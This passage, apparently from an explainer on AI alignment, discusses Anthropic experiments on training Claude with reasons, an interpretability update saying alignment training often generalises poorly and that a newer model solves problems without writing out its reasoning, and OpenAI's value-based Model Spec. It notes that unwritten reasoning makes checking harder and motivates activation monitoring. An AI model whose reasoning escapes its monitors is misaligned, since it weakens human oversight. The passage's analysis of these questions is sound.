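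These results partly address Kasat's worry about ventriloquism, because practice in explaining good conduct changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. But the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer Anthropic's best models. The team also says it can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations it didn't test.

Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. Writing in December for the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May experiments, which found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it makes their results look more like a promising exception than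 a general solution.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to check whether reasons guide a model's behavior, because more of the relevant reasoning may not appear in its answer. His team therefore wants to monitor models' activations directly.

OpenAI has also moved towards giving its models reasons. On 29 October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. The company dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, kept firm limits and human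 oversight, and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

The document states what OpenAI wants and is not evidence of how its models behave. Values are also harder to test than detailed rules. An inspector can easily check whether a care robot obeys a limit of three glasses of wine. To judge how well it balances care against human agency, she would have to watch it respond to many different people who ask for a fourth glass.
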